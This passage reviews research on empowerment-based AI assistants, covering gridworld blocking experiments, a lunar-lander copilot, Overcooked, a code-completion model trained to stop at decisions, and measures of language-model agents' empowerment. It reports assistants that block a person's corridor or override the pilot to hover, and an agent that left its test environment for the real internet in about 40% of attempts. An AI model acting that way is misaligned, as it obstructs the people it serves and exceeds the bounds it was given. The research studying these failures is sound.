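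Goals that have little else in common often share an instrumental step like this one. Franzmeyer and colleagues connect their reward to Turner and colleagues' work on why optimal agents with many different goals tend to keep options available. An assistant that handles the shared steps should therefore help with most goals. This is particularly useful when the leader is a person, because people's goals can be hard to express, ambiguous or even contradictory, as Franzmeyer and colleagues point out.

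The argument is about averages, though, and the leader has one particular goal. Opening a door is a favourable case because it adds destinations without removing any. An assistant can also increase choice by keeping the leader away from places with few options, which is a problem if the leader wants to go to one of them.

### Blocking a corridor

In the Dead End grid, the door is always open and the apple is at the end of a narrow corridor. The leader can get the apple without help, so the assistant only has to keep out of the way. An assistant with a short horizon and a high discount factor stood at the entrance to the corridor and kept the leader out. The assistant's reward was working as designed, since the leader would have had few choices in the corridor, but the leader could no longer reach the apple.

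In the open part of a grid, a leader that moves at random has five options at each step, so its one-step discrete choice is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. At the end of a corridor, it can only stay put or go back, so it has 1 bit. An assistant that looks one step ahead therefore earns 1.32 bits more for every step the leader spends in the open part instead of at the end of the corridor. Patience makes this problem worse, because a patient assistant is more willing to spend time getting into position.

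With a long horizon, blocking the corridor lowers the assistant's reward instead of raising it. Suppose the grid has 20 open cells and a corridor of 4 cells, and the horizon is long enough for the leader to get from any cell to any other. Entering the corridor doesn't reduce the leader's long-term options, because it can come back out. With the corridor open, the leader can reach 24 cells, which gives it 4.58 bits of empowerment. If the assistant blocks the entrance, the leader can reach only 20, which gives it 4.32 bits. In the experiment, an assistant with a long horizon and a high discount factor stayed out of the leader's way.

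A long horizon works here only because the leader can leave the corridor. Suppose a door locks behind the leader once it goes in. Outside, the leader has 4.58 bits of empowerment if the entrance is open and 4.32 bits if the assistant blocks it. Inside, the leader can reach only 4 cells, or 2 bits, for the rest of the run. An assistant with a long horizon would then have a strong reason to block the entrance. People often want to do things that close off options, such as signing a contract or going home for the night and locking the door, and an assistant rewarded only for keeping their options open would tend to get in the way.

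### Gathering apples together

The larger experiments used immediate choice as the reward. The first used level-based foraging, a grid game in which two agents must stand next to an apple at the same time to collect it. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained two agents together with a shared reward for collecting apples. They then stopped training one of them, made it the leader, and paired it with a new assistant that received no reward for apples.

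The researchers first checked whether the leader's immediate choice tracked its success. On average, the leader's policy was more varied when its partner cooperated than when its partner moved at random, so immediate choice could give an assistant a useful training signal. The leader then collected more apples with an assistant rewarded for increasing the leader's choice than with a partner that moved at random or one that sought variety in its own states, and about as many as with a partner trained directly on the leader's reward.

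The leader had already learned to forage with a cooperative partner, so it went to apples that it could collect only if another agent joined it. Assisting would be harder if the leader had learned to work alone, or if it changed its behaviour in response to the assistant's mistakes.

### Protecting a leader from pursuers

The second experiment was a game of tag in a continuous two-dimensional arena, where several adversaries chased a leader that was penalised each time they caught it. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the adversaries and the leader first, froze them, and then added three assistants rewarded for the leader's immediate choice. The assistants also received a small penalty for leaving the arena. The other agents couldn't observe the assistants, so the assistants had to protect the leader by physically getting in the adversaries' way.

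Immediate choice is a sensible reward signal here. When an adversary is close, a well-trained leader strongly prefers to move away from it, so its policy has low entropy. The entropy is higher when the adversaries are far away, because the leader's direction matters less. An assistant therefore increases its own reward by keeping adversaries away. The adversaries caught the leader less often when the assistants were trained on immediate choice than when they were trained on the leader's own reward.

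This difference must come from training, because an assistant that had learned to maximise the leader's reward perfectly would do at least as well at the leader's task as any other. A penalty for being caught arrives only when the leader is caught, so the assistant gets little information about which of its earlier actions helped or hurt. Immediate choice, by contrast, changes at every step. The experiment is therefore good evidence that choice can be easier to learn from than a sparse task reward, but it doesn't suggest that choice better describes what the leader wants.

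The assistant also gets indirect information about the leader's goal. It never sees the leader's reward, but immediate choice depends on the policy that the leader learned by maximising that reward. When an adversary approaches, the leader's policy favours fewer actions because the leader has learned that being caught is bad. If the leader were untrained and moved at random, immediate choice would be the same wherever the adversaries were, and the assistants would have no reason to stop them.

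## Clearing blocks and steadying a lander for people

Franzmeyer and colleagues compared the assistants in their gridworlds with an earlier method, Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), which had mixed results in the Door grid. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) designed AvE to help people, and they believe it was the first method to use empowerment successfully to assist real users. Most research on assistance at the time relied on goal inference, which can fail if the person behaves in ways the assistant doesn't expect or has a goal the assistant doesn't consider. Du and colleagues wanted to know whether an assistant could avoid such mistakes by giving the person more control instead of guessing their goal.

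### Why two of the four doors don't matter

Du and colleagues introduce the idea with a sketch of a robot that operates four doors, A, B, C and D. The person wants to go through C, but a robot using goal inference wrongly guesses B. A robot that tries to increase the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D as well would not increase it further, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

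Suppose the person is standing in a hall and each door leads to a single room. With every door shut, the person can only be in the hall, so they have 0 bits of empowerment. With doors B and C open, they can be in three places, which gives $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. Opening A and D as well adds no place the person can reach, so the figure stays at 1.58. The number of open doors is therefore a poor measure of how much the robot has helped. The robot needs to know how large the person is and where each door leads, but not where the person wants to go.

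The score is no lower with all four doors open, so a robot rewarded only on this score would have no preference between opening two doors and opening four. To make it leave A and D shut, a designer would have to add a small penalty for opening a door.

The same paper describes a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry the person to the other end. Either way the person gets through, but Du and colleagues want an assistant that can clear the path and let the person walk.

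### The reward and two stand-ins for empowerment

AvE adds the person's empowerment to whatever reward the assistant already has:

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h).$$

Here $s_a$ is the assistant's state, $s_h$ is the person's, and $c$ sets how much the person's empowerment counts. Du and colleagues describe the original reward as covering things that don't depend on the person's goal, such as a robot's need to avoid collisions. They kept to this in the block experiment, where the assistant that moved blocks received no reward when the person reached the goal, but in the landing game they rewarded the copilot for landing in the right place. So only the block experiment tests whether an assistant can help without a task reward.

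Computing empowerment exactly is too slow when a person is at the controls, so Du and colleagues used two proxies. For the grid, they simulated 1,000 random trajectories from the current state, counted the distinct final states of the person and the blocks, and took the logarithm of that count. Salge and colleagues had used a similar count for the agents that built bridges and dams.

Counting doesn't work in a continuous space, so for the lander the researchers simulated 10 random trajectories and used the variance of its final positions. This variance is quick to compute but is not measured in bits.

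### Freeing a person who is boxed in

In the block experiment, a simulated person walks greedily towards a goal on a grid. The blocks are too heavy for the person to move, but the assistant can move a block into any adjacent open cell. The assistant sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. Du and colleagues concentrated on two starting positions. In one, four blocks surround the person at the centre of the grid, and in the other, two blocks trap the person in a corner.

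The assistant has a strong incentive to free the person. On a 5×5 grid, a person boxed in at the centre can only stay put, so their empowerment is 0 bits. Once the assistant moves one of the four blocks a cell further out, the person can reach all 21 cells without a block, and their empowerment rises to 4.39 bits over a long enough horizon.

The researchers compared this assistant with one that inferred the person's goal by keeping a probability for each candidate goal and updating it after every action the person took. One version of the goal-inference assistant considered two candidates, including the true goal, another considered two wrong candidates, and a third considered every cell. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal within 1,000 steps, and the average number of steps in the successful trials.

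| Assistant | Boxed in at the centre | Trapped in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (1.91 steps) | 100% (4.10 steps) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100% (2.57) | 100% (4.35) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% (3.30) | 92% (4.51) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% (2.27) | 90% (4.35) |
| Empowerment, by counting end states | 100% (4.80) | 100% (5.24) |
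| Variance of end states | 100% (6.71) | 99% (8.79) |

Given a short, correct list of goals, goal inference was as reliable as empowerment and faster. At the centre, the person took 87% more steps with the empowerment assistant, and in the corner 20% more. This is probably because an assistant that doesn't know the goal often opens a way out on the wrong side.

The step counts leave out failed trials, so they make goal inference look better than it was where it was unreliable. The assistant that considered every cell averaged 2.27 steps, but only over the half of its trials that succeeded. If each failure counted as the full 1,000 steps, its average would be about 501.

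These failures all happened in much the same way. The assistant was mistaken or unsure about where the person was going and put a block on top of the goal. The person then walked up to the block and waited. Because the person had stopped moving, the assistant learned nothing more about the goal and left the block where it was.

An empowerment assistant can get out of this situation. A person standing in the open has five choices at each step, including staying put, and a block next to them removes one. Moving the block away therefore raises their one-step empowerment from 2 bits to 2.32. Du and colleagues suggest using goal inference when the assistant is confident and switching to empowerment when the person gets stuck.

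This remedy works only if the assistant is rewarded for the person's options over a short horizon of a few steps. If the horizon is long enough for the person to reach any free cell, a block reduces the number of reachable cells by one wherever it is, so the assistant gains nothing by moving it off the goal.

The experiment is good evidence that an assistant can free someone without knowing where they want to go, but weaker evidence about how the two methods compare in general. The simulated person gave up as soon as a block covered the goal, whereas a real person would probably point at the block or complain, and an assistant could learn from that. A trapped person is also a favourable case for empowerment, because almost every goal requires getting out first. A reviewer of *AvE* made a similar point in the 2020 reviews published by NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The reviewer wrote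 that in both of the paper's experiments, having more reachable states translates directly into a better chance of reaching the goal.

### A copilot for the lunar lander

Lunar Lander is a simple video game that people find very hard. The player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, whose position changes each game. The game ends if the craft crashes or flies off the screen, or if time runs out.

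The copilot comes from *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018). It learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring, given the state of the craft and what the player is doing. It then rules out the actions that are much worse than the best one and carries out whichever of the rest is most like the player's own. If the worst action is worth 0 and the best is worth 10, the tolerance that Reddy and colleagues used with people would allow any action worth at least 4, so a player who chooses a reasonable action keeps control.

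In AvE, the copilot can't see the flags, but it has a record of the player's last 20 actions. It is rewarded for landing between the flags, so it helps to infer from those actions where the player is heading. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a copilot trained this way will implicitly try to infer the goal, though they consider this very difficult. A reviewer thought the result looked like a mixture of empowerment and goal inference, which seems right. The experiment tests whether the variance bonus improves a copilot that is already rewarded for helping with the task.

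The researchers first tried it with simulated pilots. They trained a pilot that could see the flags, and it landed successfully 58.2% of the time. They paired the copilots with four much worse pilots. One did nothing. The laggy pilot repeated its previous action with probability 0.85, and the noisy pilot took a wrong action with probability 0.3. The sensor pilot steered left or right towards the flags but never fired the main engine. The table shows the percentage of successful landings over 100 episodes, averaged over 10 training runs.

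| Pilot | Alone | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Laggy | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Noisy | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Sensor | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The bonus made the largest difference for the noisy pilot, which landed less often with the ordinary copilot than on its own. It made almost no difference for the laggy pilot. The pilot that does nothing gives no clue about where the flags are, so its improvement, if it isn't chance, must come from better flying rather than better guesses about the goal.

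The comparison slightly favours the bonus because Du and colleagues tried values of $c$ from 0.00001 to 10 and kept the best, 0.001, while the ordinary copilot had no such setting to tune. They also report each pilot's results with the copilot that worked best for that pilot.

### Twenty people at the controls

The researchers then recruited 20 people aged 21 to 49. Each person practised for 25 episodes and then played 50 with each copilot, without being told how the two differed. The researchers varied which copilot came first so that they wouldn't mistake a player's growing experience for a better copilot. Both copilots had already trained for 500 episodes with the laggy pilot, and they continued to learn as each person played.

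People landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that received the bonus ($p < 0.0001$). The copilot with the bonus slowed the craft down and kept it upright, which gave the player time to steer. The ordinary copilot sometimes let the craft build up too much speed, or took over and flew away from the flags.

The survey results were less clear. People rated seven statements about each copilot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). With that many comparisons, at least one difference could easily look significant by chance, so Du and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The only difference that remained significant was that people agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55, corrected $p = 0.007$).

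They also rated the copilot with the bonus higher for leaving them enough control over the craft (4.7 against 3.6) and for improving their performance (6.4 against 5.6). Both differences were significant before the correction but not after it (p = 0.175 and 0.21). When people compared the two copilots directly, their average preference for the one with the bonus was 4.9 out of 7, where 4 is neutral, although the most common answer was 7.

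People landed about twice as often with the copilot, but the study doesn't show that they felt more in control, which is closer to what empowerment is supposed to provide. One reason may be that, as several people commented, the copilot steadied the craft but took away some of their control over the side thrusters. Most managed to work with this because a slow, stable craft is easier to guide, even with weaker steering.

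The study also didn't test people playing without a copilot after they had practised. It shows that the bonus improved this copilot, but not how much either copilot helped compared with playing alone.

### Whose control the bonus measures

The lander bonus doesn't distinguish the player's control from the copilot's. The calculation applies random thruster settings to the craft and measures how far apart the end points are, so for a given position and speed it gives the same result whether the copilot follows every command or ignores them all. The measure that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use for people does fall when the assistant ignores the person.

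When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because random thrusts can carry the craft to more places from the air than from the ground. A reviewer had pointed out that the variance should shrink as the craft approaches its landing site, which would reward the copilot for preventing the landing. The landing reward and a very small $c$ limited this tendency.

According to Du and colleagues, the bonus produced the steadier flying without a hand-written rule. But a designer can also reward steady flying directly. In 2018, Reddy and colleagues used a reward that penalised speed and tilt, reasoning that both are dangerous wherever the player wants to land. In their study, 12 people landed more often and crashed less often with the copilot than alone, though some felt it stabilised the craft too aggressively. The case for a general measure like empowerment is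 stronger in tasks where the designer doesn't know in advance what makes a system easy to control.

Even a correct measure of the player's control would not capture how easy that control is to use. *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a keyboard with its keys shuffled. Every key still produces one character, so the typist has exactly as much control as before, but the keyboard is much harder to use. Salge and Polani accepted the same limitation when their robot could score equally well by going the opposite way from where a person points.

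To capture ease of use, they assume that people give less erratic commands when an interface is intuitive. If $x$ is the person's command and the state goes from $s$ to $s'$, they reward the interface for

$$I(X; S, S') = I(S; X) + I(X; S' \mid S).$$

The last term is the person's control over the next state. The term before it is high when the person gives different commands in different situations but similar commands in the same situation, which is unlikely if the person is pressing keys to find out what the keys do. They used this quantity, with no task reward, to train an interface that let someone fly the lander with hand gestures. This experiment comes closer than AvE to testing assistance in this game without a task reward, but the only player was the paper's first author.

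Copilots that use more knowledge of the task have since done much better. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) trained an expert that could see the flags, then used it to build a copilot that could not. The copilot takes over only when its action is better than the player's for every possible landing site. Eight people landed successfully 14% of the time alone and 91.7% of the time with this copilot. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for AvE because the game and controls were different. Like AvE's copilot, this one infers the goal implicitly from the player's actions, but the takeover rule limits the damage from a wrong guess. That rule requires an expert already trained on the task.

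### Is variance a fair substitute?

Much of the criticism of AvE concerned its use of variance as a stand-in for empowerment. One reviewer thought that calling the method an application of empowerment was a strong claim, since the two quantities differ so much. Another objected that the paper supported claims about empowerment in general with results from the lander, where the copilot had only the variance bonus.

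The two quantities do agree in some simple cases. If outcomes lie along a line and the noise is the same everywhere, an agent whose pushes spread the outcomes more widely usually has more distinguishable outcomes to choose from. Du and colleagues compared maps of variance and empowerment for a pendulum. Both quantities were highest at the upright position and low wherever the pendulum had too little energy to go over the top.

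But variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, while empowerment measures how many of them the agent can choose between. In a building with a ground floor and ten floors above it, a lift that stops only at the bottom and the top gives its passengers 1 bit of empowerment, and the variance of the floor number is 25 if they use both stops equally often. A lift that stops at all eleven floors gives them 3.46 bits, but the variance is only 10 if they use every floor equally often, so an assistant rewarded for variance would choose the first lift.

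Noise causes a more dangerous error, because the variance also counts outcomes that are due to chance, as entropic choice did for the leader on ice. One reviewer asked what would happen if an assistant used the variance to steer a person's wheelchair across a road. At a pedestrian crossing, the person almost certainly reaches the other side. Crossing through traffic elsewhere has a higher variance because it has many possible outcomes, including terrible ones.

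Du and colleagues conceded the point about noise, acknowledging in the final paper that the stand-in assumes the same noise everywhere and a signal much stronger than the noise. They left a rigorous study for later. They argued that a copilot that learns while someone is playing needs a quick calculation more than an accurate one. They also added the variance results for the block grid after a reviewer asked for them. In the corner, the variance assistant failed in 1% of trials, occasionally by leaving a block on the goal, while goal inference failed in 8% or 10% when its candidate goals were wrong or too numerous.

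This is a reasonable defence of using the variance in those two settings. It doesn't address the wheelchair example, because neither the pendulum nor the grid has places where outcomes are much more random than elsewhere. One reviewer found the new grid results convincing and raised their score, while another lowered theirs slightly because the paper still didn't examine the method rigorously. The final NeurIPS assessment described the test environments as simplistic but recommended accepting the paper as a good step forward.

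The grid results also came from problems with at most four blocks. When *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) repeated the task with five, seven and ten blocks, AvE did worse than an assistant that moved blocks at random.

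## Assisting in a kitchen game and in programming

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Vivek Myers, Evan Ellis and colleagues, replaces AvE's simulated random actions with a measure learned from what the person does. Several of the same researchers later used the idea to train an assistant that completes a programmer's code.

### Learning how much a person's actions matter

Myers and colleagues call their method Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). It estimates the person's effective empowerment, $I(a_H; s_+ \mid s)$, where $a_H$ is the action the person takes in state $s$ and $s_+$ is the state a random number of steps later.

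ESR learns this quantity through contrastive learning, a kind of matching task. The computer pairs each moment in a batch of recorded play with a state that followed it, then shuffles the pairs to create mismatches. One neural network turns each moment into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each later state. Training adjusts the networks so that the inner product of the two lists is high when the moment and the later state belong together and low when they don't.

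ESR does the task in two versions. In the first, the description $\phi$ of a moment includes the state, the assistant's action $a_R$ and the person's action. In the second, the description $\phi'$ leaves out the person's action. If $\psi$ describes the later state, a well-trained pair of networks gives, up to a constant,

$$\phi(s,a_R,a_H)\cdot\psi(s_+) = \log\frac{P(s_+ \mid s,a_R,a_H)}{P(s_+)}, \qquad \phi'(s,a_R)\cdot\psi(s_+) = \log\frac{P(s_+ \mid s,a_R)}{P(s_+)}.$$

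Subtracting the second from the first cancels $P(s_+)$, which is how common the later state is overall. The difference is the assistant's reward:

$$r = \big(\phi(s,a_R,a_H)-\phi'(s,a_R)\big)\cdot\psi(s_+).$$

The reward is positive if the person's action made the later state more likely. With the lamp whose switch works 90% of the time, a push that works gives a reward of $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85$ bits, and a push that fails gives $\log_2(0.1/0.5) = -2.32$ bits. The average is 0.53 bits, which matches the exact calculation. The assistant then learns from this reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. It doesn't need to know the person's goal, but it must observe the person's actions, which Myers and colleagues say could be difficult in practice.

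Effective empowerment measures what the person does rather than what they could do, which avoids the failure in which a robot connected useless switches instead of making the person's four goals attainable. A person pursuing one of those goals never touches the switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate that the person's actions carry zero bits when the switches are connected and 2 bits when the goals are attainable, so a robot rewarded for effective empowerment would make the goals attainable. Even without such switches, the two measures often rank different states highest. In 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, the state with the most empowerment also had the most effective empowerment only 57.8% of the time, for a person who always takes the best action for their goal.

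The drawback, as with entropic choice, is that options the person never uses don't count. If someone has given up on a locked door, the assistant gets no reward for unlocking it until that person tries the handle again.

### From empowerment to the person's reward

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between this measure and how well the person does:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J.$$

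$\mathcal{E}$ is the discounted sum of the person's effective empowerment, $J$ is the discounted reward the person can expect, averaged over possible goals, and $e$ is 2.718. The number $\beta$ describes how consistently the person chooses better actions over worse ones. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The person is "Boltzmann-rational", which means that they take each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the reward they can expect after taking it. $Q$ depends on the assistant's actual policy, so the person must in effect know how the assistant will respond.
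- The person's reward function is random. After shifting and scaling, it is equally likely to be any division of a fixed total among a finite number of states.
- There are policies for the person and the assistant under which every state has a positive probability of occurring.
- The discount factor $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, so the measure looks very far ahead.
- The state includes the history of earlier states and of the person's earlier actions.

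The proof has two main steps. First, far enough in the future, the direct effect of any one action has worn off. The action still carries information about where the person will be, but only because it is evidence about their goal, so it can't tell us more about the future than it does about the goal. Second, the information about the goal is itself limited, because an action reveals a goal only if the goal makes some actions better than others, and the size of that advantage depends on how much reward is available.

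The guarantee is fairly weak. It can be rewritten as $J \ge (e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$, on a scale where $J$ is at most 1. If $\mathcal{E}$ is 1 in natural units, the person's average reward is at least 0.27 for $\beta = 10$ but only 0.027 for $\beta = 100$. The same amount of empowerment therefore guarantees a lower average reward for someone who makes better decisions. Like the argument for increasing choice, the theorem is about an average over goals. Myers and colleagues point out that having a child limits where a family can go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't stop people from having children.

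The theorem depends on the assumption that the person knows how the assistant will respond. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues return to their interface that delivers either of two goals with a probability of 0.9, and swap its outputs so that pursuing one goal produces the other. The outcome still reveals 0.9 bits about the person's goal, but the person never attains it. Someone who knew about the swap would ask for the opposite goal, so the example doesn't contradict the theorem, but a person who is new to the assistant wouldn't know to do this.

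### Blocks and onions

Myers and colleagues tested ESR on the block grid with two, five, seven and ten blocks, averaging over 20 training runs. They compared it with AvE, goal inference, a method that infers the person's reward function, and an assistant that acts at random. With two blocks, ESR and AvE ended up about equal, though AvE learned faster. With more blocks, ESR did much better than AvE, and the earlier methods all failed. A greedy version of ESR, which took whichever action was most empowering at that moment, did far worse than the normal version with $\gamma = 0.9$. We would expect this if freeing the person takes preparatory moves that help only later.

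The harder test was Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The assistant received the kitchen as an image and got no reward for dishes. Its partner was a program trained to imitate human players. The table shows the average score in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
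| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The fairest comparison is with the random assistant, because the simulated cook can evidently do a lot without competent help. Compared with that baseline, ESR raised the score by 21% in the first kitchen, 40% in the second and 32% in the third. The result for Coordination Ring is the least certain, since it comes from only five training runs and every score there is low. In Cramped Room, reward inference and AvE did much worse than the random assistant, perhaps because a badly placed assistant can easily block a narrow kitchen.

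In Coordination Ring, the ESR assistant learned to wait until the person put an onion in an empty pot and then add one itself. Another pot was already nearly full, so an assistant trying to finish a dish quickly would probably have gone there. Myers and colleagues describe this as following the person's lead. The reward also directly encourages it, because the person's onion has more influence on the future if the assistant's next move depends on it. The same incentive could make an assistant hold back useful work until the person acts. Judging by the scores, this didn't do much harm in Overcooked, but no real people took part.

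### A programming assistant that stops at decisions

Programmers often use assistants that suggest the next piece of code as they type. A common annoyance is a long suggestion that starts well but then makes a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops when the programmer next has a real decision to make.

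Their assistant is a large language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The state is the text written so far, and the programmer's action is the next token they type. Ellis and colleagues look only one action ahead and use the fact that mutual information can't exceed entropy:

$$I(\text{next token};\ \text{future text} \mid \text{text so far}) \le H(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}).$$

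If the next token is easy to predict, the programmer has little empowerment while typing it, so the assistant may as well type it for them. The method, called Empower, applies this as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model calculate the probability $p$ of the text after the cut, adding one token at a time.
3. Keep the longest continuation for which $-\log_2 p$ is below a threshold $\eta$.
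4. Train the assistant to produce this continuation and then stop.

With $\eta = 0.32$, the continuation must have a combined probability of at least 80%. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95. At the fifth, the programmer chooses between several approaches, and the probability is 0.4. The first four have a combined probability of 0.89 and all five have 0.36, so the assistant learns to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer. In practice, it writes things like the rest of a function's header or the end of a line.

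The assistant can also stop where there is nothing to decide. In a stretch of routine code where every token has a probability of 0.99, the combined probability drops below 80% at the 23rd token, so the assistant stops.

Unlike the other assistants described so far, this one never receives the person's empowerment as a reward. Empowerment is only the reason for choosing certain training examples. The method needs only a collection of programs, not user ratings. Ellis and colleagues used 4,138 competition problems, each with one attempted solution, right or wrong, written by the language model that later played the programmer.

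### Simulated programmers

The researchers first tested the assistants on 554 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. A language model played the programmer. In each of up to 50 rounds, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with each of two models as the programmer. The alternatives include untrained assistants, some with a limit on the length of suggestions, and assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length.

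| Assistant model | Gemma-3-27B-it as programmer: Empower | Best alternative | Llama-3.3-70B as programmer: Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 28.2 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 10.1 | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 10.1 | 24.9 | 17.4 |

Empower came first in every comparison, although its lead with Qwen3-8B and the Llama programmer is within the margin of error. The abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but that is about the size of the largest such improvement in the detailed results (28.2% against 9.7%), and most are much smaller.

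The researchers also used a score that gives a correct solution less credit the more text the programmer had to read and write. With Gemma as the programmer, Empower scored about 0.15 with each assistant model, and no alternative scored above 0.09. Acceptance rates were less informative, because the Llama programmer accepted suggestions most often from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens but solved fewer problems with it than with Empower.

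Ellis and colleagues don't give a score for the programmer working alone, so these results can't show that any of the assistants helped. Both programmers are larger models than their assistants. Neither programmer could change code once it was in the program, so an accepted mistake was permanent. This favours a cautious assistant, and even one that wrote nothing might have done well.

### Eighteen people

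Ellis and colleagues then ran a study with 18 people. Each worked on one of two short Python problems, alone for 25 minutes and then with two assistants for 15 minutes each, in random order. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. One was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without this training and with suggestions limited to 20 tokens.

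Of 18 people, 14 (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more than the other assistant ($p = 0.015$). The p-value matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which also allows for the opposite result, would give about 0.03. A smaller majority, 61%, found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.24$).

| | Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
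| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in acceptance ($p = 0.0002$) and deletion ($p = 0.012$) were significant. But Empower's suggestions were about half as long as the other assistant's, so people had less to delete. Assuming the accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of the text they accepted from the other assistant. They also accepted fewer suggestions from Empower, about 17 per person compared with 21.

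The study is reasonable evidence that programmers prefer a less intrusive assistant. It doesn't show that stopping at uncertain points is better than just keeping suggestions short, since participants didn't try an assistant with a lower length limit. The study also doesn't report whether participants solved the problems faster or more often.

*From Guessing to Placeholding* (2026) offers some separate support for using uncertainty to find decisions. It studies assistants that leave a placeholder where they are unsure what the programmer wants. Entropy was higher where people thought a placeholder belonged, but applying a fixed entropy threshold to an untrained model's output brought no benefit. Empower uses its threshold earlier, to select training examples, so this result doesn't count directly against it.

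### Measuring language models' own empowerment

A language model that browses websites or operates software is also an agent, and its own empowerment may indicate how capable it is. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured it in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* with a method called EELMA. Like ESR, EELMA trains networks to match moments with later states, with and without the action, and subtracts one score from the other, but its states are text. A method that counts distinct states would treat "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two states, although they describe the same one. EELMA therefore first passes the text through a language model that gives passages with similar meanings similar lists of numbers.

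In a small gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the researchers could calculate the true values, the estimates ranked states much as the true values did (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94). When the researchers randomly reworded the gridworld's descriptions, the typical error was 0.05 bits for EELMA and 0.30 bits for counting. Agents that reasoned step by step before acting had 0.19 bits of effective empowerment in the gridworld, compared with 0.01 bits for agents that didn't.

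On WebArena, a set of imitation websites for testing agents, models with more empowerment generally completed tasks better on three of the four kinds of site. Across all sites and models, the correlation was only 0.39, though measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was correlated even less with performance. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, left the test environment for the real internet in about 40% of its attempts at tasks on a copy of Reddit, which raised its empowerment but didn't help with the tasks. In a customer service test where every model nearly always failed, the smallest models had the highest empowerment because they invented commands that didn't exist and received many different error messages.

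Song and colleagues also removed the automatic login from one site, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average empowerment of 0.27 bits, against −0.09 for invalid ones. The negative figure is an estimation error, since true mutual information can't be below zero. A password thus has the same kind of value as a key. A monitor could use such jumps in empowerment to detect when an agent gains access to something, without needing a list of everything to watch for.

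### What is left of the definition when states are text

EELMA keeps most of the definition of effective empowerment, but it depends on a language model to decide which texts describe the same state. Two error messages with different wording may count as two outcomes even though nothing has changed in the world. Designers made the same choice by hand in Crafter when they selected which variables counted, but the language model's choice is harder to inspect.

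Empower keeps much less of the definition. It takes no maximum over ways of acting and looks only one action ahead. If the state is the whole program, the next state still contains the token that the programmer typed, so the token can always be recovered from the future text. The mutual information then equals the token's entropy, and effective empowerment measures only how unpredictable the programmer is. Part of the formula normally removes uncontrolled variety, but here there is none to remove because text appears exactly as typed.

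How unpredictable a choice is gives only a rough measure of how much it matters in a program. Whether to call a variable `total` or `result` may be a toss-up, so it counts as one bit of empowerment, the same as an even choice between two algorithms. Conversely, nearly everyone may sort a list in ascending order, so the assistant would do that too, even for the rare programmer who needs descending order. That programmer can still reject the suggestion if they notice the problem.

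A measure of what the program does, such as its output on a range of inputs, would treat the two variable names as equivalent and the two sort orders as different. It would be closer to the original idea of control over outcomes, but would take much more computation.

### When the user would rather delegate

Empower assumes that people want to make the unpredictable choices themselves. This suited the participants in the study, who were trying to solve a problem. Someone who just wants a working program may only care about deciding what it should do, and would get little from an assistant that stops every few words.

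The objective doesn't determine how much the assistant should leave to the user. Ellis and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.32 in the simulations, but they used $\eta = 4$ with people because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer it. At that setting, a continuation needs a total probability of only about 6%, so the assistant learns to write past as many as three choices between two equally likely options before it stops. Even people who wanted to write the program themselves were apparently happy to leave some decisions to the assistant.

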